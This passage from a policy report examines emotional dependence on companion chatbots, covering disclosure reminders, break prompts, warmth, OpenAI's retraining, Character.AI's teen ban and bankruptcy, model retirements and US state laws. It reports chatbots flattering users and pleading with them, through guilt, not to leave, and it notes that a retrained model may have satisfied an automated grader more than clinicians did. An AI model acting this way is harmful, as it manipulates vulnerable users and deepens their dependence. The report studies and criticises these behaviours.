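Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, disputed this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people attached to chatbots already know they are talking to software. Many confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could deepen the bond. It could also distress someone who has nobody else to talk to. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warns that some vulnerable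 users might even consider suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot.

There is good evidence that users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one that saw no AI label, knew that they had been talking to an AI. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. Any effect of the label on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than about five points. However, this was one short political conversation, and a reminder might affect someone differently after months of nightly chats.

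The predictions that reminders will cause harm are more speculative, because they are based on research on confiding and loneliness and on one young person's final message, not on a test of reminders. Some evidence also supports New York's wording. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with warm models raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about five points out of 100, compared with cold models. Someone can know that a chatbot isn't human and still think it has feelings, so some users may learn something new from the sentence about emotion.

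Telling users about the chatbot's instructions might work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to persuade the user and hide that aim. This halved the change in opinion to 6.3 points, and people rated the chatbot about five points colder. A companion app could similarly tell users when its chatbot has been instructed to keep them talking, but nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces dependence.

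Warnings about specific replies raise users' awareness, but their effect on behaviour is less clear. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. It used a second AI model to check each reply and flag problems such as flattery or claims to have human feelings. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change what they did. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing the flattery. With 45 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

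### Break prompts and time limits

A break prompt interrupts a long session in case the user has lost track of time. OpenAI added gentle ones to ChatGPT in 2025 but gave no results for them in its announcement. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires one at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Prompts that far apart would miss many dependent people, such as the widower in an earlier example who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes each night. More frequent prompts would reach him, but people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often.

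A hard limit is more forceful, and the closest test of one is the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks. The block slightly reduced loneliness but did not clearly reduce problematic use. Two weeks after access returned, the blocked group scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on problematic use than the comparison group, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). The blocked group also said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

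The researchers blocked more than 30 AI assistants, so participants could not easily switch to another, but a company can limit only its own product. Someone locked out of Replika at eleven at night can open ChatGPT instead, and Replika would still record a drop in late-night use.

### Less warmth, flattery and pleading

A developer can make a chatbot less warm by retraining it or changing its instructions. The trials described earlier suggest that this should reduce attachment, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that it need not make the product worse. People rated warm models no more helpful than cold ones, and over time they found the cold models more engaging and the warm ones less appealing.

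Making a chatbot too cold can hurt people. At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. Making an overly warm chatbot slightly cooler could also backfire by increasing people's attachment, which peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

Reducing warmth would probably reduce sycophancy too. When Kirk and colleagues changed their model from very cold to very warm, its score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. Lowering warmth may not have the opposite effect for every product, since Cheng and colleagues found that a colder tone did not undo the effects of sycophantic advice, so developers should measure both warmth and sycophancy.

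Pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye is the easiest behaviour to remove, and one of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested never did it. Similar messages on the account-deletion page are just as easy to remove. Neuroscience News quotes one from Character.AI telling departing users that they would lose "the love we shared". Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting conversations end naturally and users leave without guilt. There is no proof that these changes would reduce dependence, but pleading messages obstruct people who have already decided to stop, so a company has little reason to wait for a trial before removing them.

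### OpenAI's retraining against emotional reliance

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to respond better to users in distress, including those who seemed too attached to the chatbot. To address emotional reliance, it trained the model to encourage contact with other people. In OpenAI's published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them. It also offers to talk at any time and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier. That question may help the user reflect, but it also keeps the conversation going.

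The results come from OpenAI's announcement and from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

| Test | Compared with | Result for emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines |
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by a model | GPT-5 in August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
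| 507 replies in difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o, an older model | 42% fewer undesirable replies |

The automated test scores imply that bad replies fell by 95%, far more than the clinicians found. The model may have become better at meeting the automated grader's criteria than the clinicians' criteria. OpenAI also built the automated test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low starting score. The different comparison models probably don't explain the gap. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger improvement.

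None of these tests measured whether users became less dependent. OpenAI could study this by following the accounts of users whom ChatGPT encourages to see friends.

OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. It also described a later update that uses safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. That approach would suit dependence well, but OpenAI designed it to address self-harm and harm to others.

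### Voice, memory and romantic role-play

Trials give little support for restricting voice or memory to reduce dependence. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who used voice ended up slightly less dependent than those who used text. In Kirk's trial, memory had almost no effect on attachment. Even without memory, participants found warm models more tailored to them than cold ones, so switching memory off may leave much of the feeling of being known.

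A month may be too short to test how a chatbot's memory affects dependence, because someone who has used one for two years has more shared history to be attached to. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest letting users delete a chatbot's memories or start over. This would give people who want to cut back a way to do it without affecting other users.

No trial appears to have tested removing romantic role-play, and the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied can't show whether romance prolongs conversations or is just more common in long ones. Restrictions on features also leave ordinary conversation unchanged. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that a month of routine conversation with an AI that had no special emotional design changed where people preferred to seek support.

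### Age checks and the exclusion of minors

Character.AI made the most drastic change when it announced in October 2025, after several lawsuits, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that it first limited them to two hours a day, with further cuts to follow, and introduced a new age-checking system. The phase-out began in the United States and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. The company also launched Stories, in which users choose how a plot develops, to keep teenagers on the site.

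No one appears to have published a measurement of how the ban on open-ended chat for teenagers affected dependence. Because the ban took effect in the United States while teenagers in some other countries still had open-ended chat, the company could have surveyed both groups before and after it and compared the changes. The company is now bankrupt, which makes a later study less likely.

It's also unclear how many teenagers the ban excluded. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, says that the site enforces age limits weakly and that users can easily enter a false age, but it has only anecdotal evidence that teenagers still get in. Even if the ban were perfectly enforced, we wouldn't know whether teenagers replaced the chatbot with friends, sleep or another chatbot.

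Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s shows how much a ban's effect depends on enforcement. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that the share of teenagers with an account fell from 52% to 42%, while use fell by only five percentage points. About half of those still using the apps said that nobody had checked their age. Use of Reddit rose slightly, which may mean that some teenagers switched to it from other apps.

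In August 2026, OpenAI began releasing a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers instead of banning them, and began trying to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) describes filters for content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. A polite conversation can pass these filters and still foster dependence.

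Koh wants governments to make age checks compulsory. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have been ineffective for social media and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The Australian results support Ambrose's doubts about bans with weak checks, but they can't show how well strict checks would work. A restricted version has one clear advantage over a ban when age detection is wrong, because an adult mistaken for a child loses some content but keeps the chatbot.

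### Testing a change on a random share of users

A chatbot developer can test a safety measure after release by changing a software setting for randomly chosen users, whereas a regulator can rarely run such a test once a drug is on sale. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. For 18 days, 9,586 new users had either a warm or a neutral persona, with the same underlying model. The warm persona increased exchanges with the chatbot by 24%. The study measured how much people used the chatbot, but not whether they became dependent on it.

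Researchers can also measure users' offline lives on this scale. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, and ate more meals alone. A developer could combine the two methods to test directly whether a change reduces dependence.

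Suppose a company wants to test a less warm version of its companion app. It randomly gives half of its consenting new users the current version and half the less warm one for 12 weeks. It then asks users whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether chatting has taken away from their sleep, work or time with other people. The main outcome is the share who report both. The company must also survey people who have left the app and ask about use of other chatbots, because otherwise a version that drove dependent users to a competitor would look like a success.

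If the two shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about this many answers per group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 3% of users would become dependent on the current version and 2.4% on the cooler one, the company needs survey answers from about 11,400 users in each group to detect the difference. If 30% of users answer, each group must have about 38,000 users. Dependent users might be less likely to answer in one group than in the other, so the company should also compare usage logs, which cover everyone. A second survey at six months would show whether any benefit lasts.

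A monitoring board from outside the company could check the results at weeks 4 and 8. With the final analysis, that makes three checks, which raise the risk of a false positive to about 11% at the usual 5% threshold. The board should therefore end the test early for an apparent benefit only on very strong evidence, such as p < 0.001. It could accept weaker evidence of harm, such as p < 0.01, and should halt the test at once if serious crises cluster in one group.

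### Is it ethical to experiment on users?

A test like this is easiest to justify when it removes a behaviour that experts suspect is harmful. Adding guilt-inducing goodbyes to see whether more people become dependent would be wrong, even if it gave a clearer answer. Researchers must also be genuinely unsure which version is better. Once the cooler version has clearly proved safer, the comparison group should get it too.

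Companies can run such experiments without telling users, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes for social media. They already change their products for everyone without asking, which exposes more people than an experiment would and reveals less about the effects. This is a reason to ask permission more often, especially when the outcome is someone's mental health, though it can also be used to defend experimenting without consent. The people who consent may be less dependent than those who refuse, which would skew the results. Asking in general terms, without revealing which chatbot behaviour will differ, would limit how much the request influences people's answers. Minors would also need a parent's consent.

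Testing changes on new users avoids altering a companion that someone already loves, though the results may not apply to long-standing users. Kirk and colleagues gave their participants a button to report harm in every conversation, weekly debriefings and, at the end of the study, information about relationships with AI. A company could offer the same, along with the right to switch versions at any time.

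### How revenue from engagement gets in the way

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* points out that companies have strong incentives to increase time spent, messages and return visits. The safer version of a chatbot may do worse on all three. On Agnes AI, people whose first message was social came back for 49% more sessions if they had the warm persona. Users may also choose the riskier product. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. If only one company removed flattery, it could lose customers to a competitor that kept it.

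The incentive is weaker for companies that charge a flat monthly fee. They pay for the computing power behind every message, so they can lose money on their heaviest users. Li and colleagues warn companies that the persona that produces the most engagement is not always the most valuable.

A company that compared versions for only a few days would probably overestimate the commercial case for warmth, because the appeal of warm models faded during Kirk's trial. It would also miss the sadness at parting, which grew over the month of the trial. Since the company controls the data and chooses what to measure, outsiders can trust a favourable result only if the company registers in advance what it will measure and for how long, and lets independent researchers do the analysis.

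## What happens when a chatbot people depend on is changed or shut down?

Some users grieve, some move to another product, and some probably benefit from the break. Nobody knows how many fall into each group, because companies have published almost nothing about how these users fared. Researchers know more about what happened when dependent opioid users lost a familiar drug. Replacing OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse seems to have pushed some people towards heroin, and patients whose doctors reduced their opioid doses later had more overdoses and mental-health crises.

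### A safer pill and a more dangerous substitute

In August 2010, Purdue introduced an OxyContin tablet that was hard to crush, cut or liquefy, and so hard to snort or inject, though people could still abuse it by swallowing it (Janoff, Perrin and colleagues, *Protocol*, 2016).

*The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), a study with authors from the drug's maker, Purdue, suggests that reformulating OxyContin to deter abuse worked. It compared the year before the change with the three years after, adjusting for the number of prescriptions. Abuse of OxyContin fell by 48% in poison-centre data, 32% in a national drug-treatment system and 27% among people prescribed the drug. Snorting and injecting fell more than swallowing, as one would expect if the new tablet was the cause. Abuse of other opioids fell two years later and by less,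 so a general decline in abuse is unlikely to explain the result. Overdose deaths reported to the manufacturer fell by 65%, but this is the weakest figure because people may have reported fewer of the deaths that occurred.

However, these measures don't capture the switch to heroin that surveys of people entering treatment had shown. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Those deaths rose faster in areas where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get before the reformulation. The researchers estimate that each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

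A product's figures can improve while total harm stays the same, because some of the people who leave may move to a more harmful substitute. If a share *s* of them move to a substitute that is *k* times as harmful, total harm falls only if *s* × *k* is less than 1. For example, if a quarter of the people who left OxyContin had moved to something four times as likely to kill them and the rest had quit, deaths would not have fallen.

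The evidence that the new tablet caused the move to heroin is inconclusive. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the research mixed, and some studies found that people were already switching before 2010. The geographical evidence is more persuasive than the timing. Powell and Pacula found that the change raised overall overdose rates in places where people had misused OxyContin, according to NBER's summary of their work, *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*. But heroin dealers may also have been expanding in those places for other reasons.

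Purdue's business motives affected when it released its safer opioid tablet. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) concludes from internal documents released through litigation that Purdue first proposed a reformulation to protect its patents and keep out a generic competitor. When Purdue won its patent case in 2006, it slowed the work until 2009. A chatbot company could similarly delay a safer version until releasing it suits the business, then make the change with little thought for existing users.

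### Cutting the dose

In April 2019, the FDA warned about the danger of stopping opioids suddenly, which the 2025 labels also stress. The agency advised reducing the dose by no more than 10–25% every two to four weeks.

Even patients whose doctors reduced their opioid dose had more trouble later. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) studied 19,377 patients on long-term opioids. One to two years after the reductions began, overdose or withdrawal was 1.57 times as frequent as before, and mental-health crises were 1.52 times as frequent. Because the study compared the same patients before and after, stable differences between people can't explain the increase. But a doctor may cut the dose because a patient is already getting into difficulty, so some of the later crises might have happened anyway.

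Other studies had mixed results. CDC (2022), the US public-health agency's prescribing guideline, cites one in which stopping opioids for at least three months was associated with about half the risk of overdose. In another, stopping was associated with more suicides but fewer overdoses. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* followed adults who had recently begun long-term, high-dose treatment. Those who started to reduce their dose within three months had fewer overdoses over the next year.

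How long patients had been taking opioids may explain part of this disagreement. The CDC guideline cites evidence that stopping was riskier for those who had taken them longer. If chatbot users are similar, it would be safer to restrict a risky feature in its first months than after people have relied on it for years. The case for gradual reduction is weaker for chatbots, though, because the body does not adapt to them as it does to opioids.

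### Replika in 2023

In February 2023, Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play without warning its users. Italy's data-protection authority had just ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Users kept their accounts, but companions that had been affectionate for months now changed the subject. Many users felt as if a stranger had replaced their partner.

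Much of the immediate support came from other users. Volunteer moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February, lifting the restriction for the users most likely to be attached to their chatbots.

De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt this update had changed their companion's identity were more likely to mourn the companion and to value the new version less. This helps explain why people grieved for an app they could still open, but it does not show how many were dependent on it. Some users moved to other companion apps, including Soulmate. Those who moved to Soulmate lost a second companion within eight months, when it closed in September 2023.

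### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After many users complained that the new model felt cold, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days and promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

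Users kept their conversations and could continue them with a newer model, but they lost GPT-4o's particular manner. To help people who missed it, OpenAI mainly offered controls for making newer models friendlier, warmer or more enthusiastic. These controls may make the change easier, but they could also restore some of the behaviour that encouraged attachment.

OpenAI's main figure was that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This appears to count all users, including those on free accounts, who could not select it, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. If ChatGPT had 100 million users on a given day, 0.1% would still be 100,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how many of them were distressed or dependent.

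OpenAI had one advantage over Purdue because it supplied the most convenient substitute, GPT-5, which clinicians had judged better than GPT-4o at handling emotional reliance. The move may therefore have reduced harm for people who stayed with ChatGPT, even though they were still using a chatbot. To check, the company could track their late-night use and signs of emotional reliance for several months before and after February. It would also have to survey those who left.

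### Closures in China

Some companion services in China closed after the country introduced rules for human-like chatbots in 2026. A nationwide rule can affect several services at once, so users may not be able to switch to a competitor as easily as they could after Replika's update. Losing access may help some people stop using companion chatbots. Others may turn to a general assistant, a foreign service or a model on their own computer, where neither the original company nor the regulator can easily see them. A fall in the use of licensed companion apps would therefore be poor evidence that dependence had fallen.

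### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI has warned users that it may close, but so far most adults have not lost their companions. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, it posted *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), which told users that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. The company expected to know by late November or early December, giving users about seven weeks to prepare for a possible closure. Users could export their data, and the post linked to support resources. The post did not mention any plan to find out how users were coping.

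Character.ai announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the company's intellectual property, but not to the app or users' chats. A judge still has to approve the main sale. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. If that sale falls through, a backup bidder is entitled to buy the platform.

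Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories are due to move to the new owner without interruption, but the accounts and data of users under 18 are not due to be transferred. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors, so they now stand to lose mainly their old conversations and whatever else remained on the site. Teenagers who registered with a false adult age will presumably have their accounts transferred too.

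Preserving users' companions after a sale can mean giving the new owner their private chats. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the Character.AI sale, arguing that the buyer should have to keep the company's original privacy promises, as The News International reports. Before the auction, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the buyer's opening bid came with no privacy limits and that the buyer had been formed only a day earlier. Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed transfer of chats, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from the state's Department of Justice. Removing every chat from the sale would protect users' secrets, but it would also erase the shared history that makes a companion feel like the same character.

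The sale may only postpone the disruption. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, so the new owner will probably have to raise prices, cut computing costs or change the product. Switching to a cheaper underlying model could change every character at once, much as Replika's update did.

### Grief, dependence or both?

How distressed someone is at losing a chatbot does not by itself show whether they were dependent on it. Someone may feel little sadness but immediately start spending five hours a night with a replacement. A person can also be dependent on a companion and grieve for it, as people grieve for a partner they relied on too much.

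The most useful evidence comes from before the change, because a distressed person may remember the relationship differently afterwards. Some patterns would help to separate grief from dependence:

| | More like ordinary grief | More like dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The user could cut back and kept up with other parts of life | The user had tried and failed to cut back, and had lost sleep or friends |
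| What the user seeks | That particular character, or someone to talk to about losing it | Any available chatbot, with the same heavy use |
| Over the next few months | Sadness fades and daily life is much as it was | The old pattern returns elsewhere, or sleep and social life improve without it |

None of these patterns is decisive, because bereaved people also lose sleep and a dependent user may want only one character. But a company that surveyed users before announcing a closure, then a week, a month and three months after it, would learn far more than from angry posts on the day.

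A company could get still better evidence by retiring a model in stages. Suppose it randomly assigns half of a model's users to lose it in March and the other half in June. In April and May, the June group is a fair comparison for the March group. The company can then see how much distress the loss causes, and whether sleep and social life get worse or better. The model is being retired anyway, so this is easier to justify than taking it away just for research. One drawback is that the June group knows it will lose the model too, and may already be upset.

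The test would need many users to detect serious harm. If one user in 1,000 has a crisis in a normal two-month period and losing the model doubles that rate, the formula in the previous section gives about 23,500 people per group. A large developer could run a test this large, but the maker of a small companion app might have to pool its results with those of other companies.

### What a discontinuation plan would contain

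Companies could write a discontinuation plan before release, while they still have the staff and money to carry it out. The plan should cover major changes to a chatbot's personality as well as shutdowns, because Replika users grieved when their chatbots changed, even though they kept their accounts.

Advance notice of a change or shutdown gives people time to save conversations, say goodbye and arrange other support. No study establishes how much notice is enough, but 15 days seems short for someone who has spoken to the same chatbot every night for a year. Notice can also prolong distress. A company should not use the notice period to sell expensive last conversations. If a chatbot is encouraging users to kill themselves, the company should remove it at once and put more effort into supporting its users.

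If a company slowly made a companion less affectionate, users might experience this as a partner losing interest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who said goodbye to the coldest model were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. A better approach would be to close the old version to new users first, then give existing users access to both the old version and its replacement for several weeks. They could get used to the new version without watching the old one deteriorate.

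Users should be able to export their conversations in a form they can read without the app, and export should remain available for a while after the chatbot is shut down. Someone with a character's description and years of chats can try to recreate it on an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. That model might lack the original's safeguards, but withholding the export would mainly hurt people who want to keep something that matters to them. A short message with the download could explain the risks and suggest where to get help.

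Companies have to refer users to more than a suicide hotline, because most people who miss a chatbot are not in immediate danger. Some began confiding in one because they couldn't afford therapy, so a list of private therapists would not help them much. Free peer groups, low-cost counselling and a way to reach staff would be more useful. A company could also privately offer extra help to users its classifier flags as possibly dependent, since a false alarm would do little harm.

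Finally, the company or an outside research group should track what people turn to after a chatbot is changed or shut down. The study that Janoff and colleagues planned is a good example. It linked the health records of members of two large health plans to death records, so it could count a heroin overdose even if the person no longer took OxyContin. A chatbot study could similarly follow consenting users instead of their accounts, and ask about other apps, general assistants and models they run themselves. Surveys are probably the only practical way to learn about models on people's own computers, because no company keeps logs of them.

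Such surveys would provide the two quantities in the earlier calculation: the share of dependent users who switch to a substitute, and how harmful the substitutes are compared with the original. If 60% switch, the closure reduces total harm only if the substitutes are, on average, less than about 1.7 times as harmful as the original. If they are more harmful than that, better support might still make the closure reduce total harm by helping more users stop altogether.

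A plan is of little use if the company runs out of money. At Character.AI's reported rate of losses, three more months of operation would cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the $24.7 million in cash the buyer agreed to pay. A reduced service might cost much less, but creditors would still have reason to object. Before they start digging, mining companies in many places must set aside money to clean up the site. Companion chatbot companies could similarly set aside enough to pay for notice, exports and follow-up, in a reserve that creditors can't reach.

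## What do current laws require after release?

Current laws mostly require companies to remind users that a chatbot is not human and to refer suicidal users to a helpline. Newer laws also ban some chatbot behaviours that foster reliance, usually only when the user is a child. No law described below clearly requires a company to find out how many of its users are emotionally dependent. Many of the newer duties do not start until 2027.

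### New York, and California's first law

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to refer them to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to remind users that no human is replying, both when they start chatting (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. Neither section requires companies to report anything, so a company could comply without the state learning how many users it had referred or how many were dependent.

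California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that this may include general-purpose chatbots. That breadth is useful because more people turn to ChatGPT for company than to Character.AI.

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to report each year, from 1 July 2027, to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Companies must give the number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may contain "only the information listed", so a company could not add its number of users or an estimate of dependence.

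The number of referrals measures how often a company's system responds, so it can rise even when fewer users express suicidal thoughts. Suppose 1,000 users express such thoughts in one year and the system catches 40% of them, producing 400 referrals. The next year, 700 users express such thoughts, but a better system catches 80% of them and makes 560 referrals. The published figure rises by 40%, although the number of users expressing suicidal thoughts has fallen by 30%.

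An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot was the first to bring up suicide. The second figure would have measured the product's own behaviour. That version also required regular independent audits, but the final law includes none of these requirements.

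Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and ask for a court order. This right is of limited use to a dependent user, because making someone dependent isn't a violation. The user would have to show that a missing notice or another specific breach had injured them.

### California's second law

On 10 September 2026, California adopted Adam's Law, a much stricter law for users under 18. It is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

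By default, children will be limited to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day across all of a company's companions. The company must also switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway on memory for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply most of the protections to everyone.

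The time limits may help heavy users, but a child who reaches the limit on one chatbot can open another company's. Switching off memory may achieve little, since it barely affected adults' attachment in Kirk's trial.

The restrictions on what a chatbot may say are better supported. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, expressing romantic interest or discouraging breaks. The chatbot also may not claim to be conscious or to understand the child because of a special relationship.

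Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and take steps to reduce them. The harms it must consider include "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". This could cover dependence, but if dependence mostly affects an unusually vulnerable minority, a company could argue that a reasonable child would not have suffered such harm.

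The law also creates two ways to report harm. Each company must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to it, and by 1 January 2028 the attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. That system could become the closest American equivalent to the FDA's database of spontaneous reports. But the law doesn't require companies to pass on the reports they receive. It also doesn't require them to tell the attorney general how many children use each product, so the state will have complaints without the user numbers needed to calculate a complaint rate.

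Companies must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and another every two years. The auditor checks whether the company has policies for complying with the law and follows them. The audit must also document any tests of whether the safeguards work. This is the closest the law comes to requiring companies to measure outcomes, but a company could satisfy it with simulated conversations, without tracking outcomes in real children.

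The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, but the public sees only a "high-level summary". Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which probably includes most dedicated companion apps, such as Character.AI.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million, far more than the FDA can fine a drug maker for breaking the terms of a REMS.

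Legislators also removed two useful provisions. Earlier versions, summarised by CalMatters (2026), would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Under that general duty, a prosecutor could have acted against a harmful product even if the company had every listed safeguard. The attorney general would also have published an annual report on the audits.

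Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in California's protections for minors. It deletes the earlier law's protections, including a break reminder every three hours. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most new California laws do. The replacement protections begin six months later.

### Washington's ban on manipulative techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or direct the chatbot at minors. The banned techniques include prompting a child to return for emotional support, building a romantic bond, asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, and pretending to feel lonely, guilty or abandoned when a child tries to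 leave, cut back or delete an account. De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using replies similar to this last technique.

Some of the bans depend on what an output is designed to do. Under such a ban, praise is prohibited only if it is excessive and "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". A company could argue that the flattery was an unintended by-product of training. California's ban on excessive flattery has no such condition, so it should be easier to enforce.

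The law protects adults much less than minors. Adults must see a notice that the chatbot is artificial at the start and every three hours, while minors must see one every hour. This part of the law doesn't stop a chatbot from begging a 19-year-old not to leave, even though the experiments on manipulative goodbyes were done on adults.

Companies must publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal users and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year. They don't have to publish how often their chatbots use a banned technique, and the law doesn't require anyone to test for this. Such a test would be easy to run, for example by having a simulated 15-year-old say goodbye to a chatbot several hundred times. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's consumer-protection law.

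### The other state laws of 2026

By the end of July, governors had signed 16 of the roughly 100 chatbot bills introduced that year, according to JCOTS. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with such laws in June, including New York and California, which had acted in 2025. The JCOTS count is later, but the totals may also differ because some counts include narrower laws. For example, WashU Law lists a Tennessee law on AI and mental health, but *Chatbot laws* does not include Tennessee.

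Several states copied California's first law. JCOTS found that most proposals included regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, crisis referrals, limits on posing as a licensed professional, extra protections for minors and some reporting. Ten of the 16 laws had specific provisions for minors.

How a law defines companion chatbots could matter as much as the duties it imposes. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. Gluck notes that this definition is narrower than those in California and Washington. A general assistant that never raises an emotional subject first may therefore fall outside Oregon's law, even if a user confides in it every night.

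Oregon requires an annual public report, but it covers the same subjects as California's, which are crisis referrals and the procedure for making them. Oregon's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and those of Idaho and Nebraska on 1 July 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well the three laws work.

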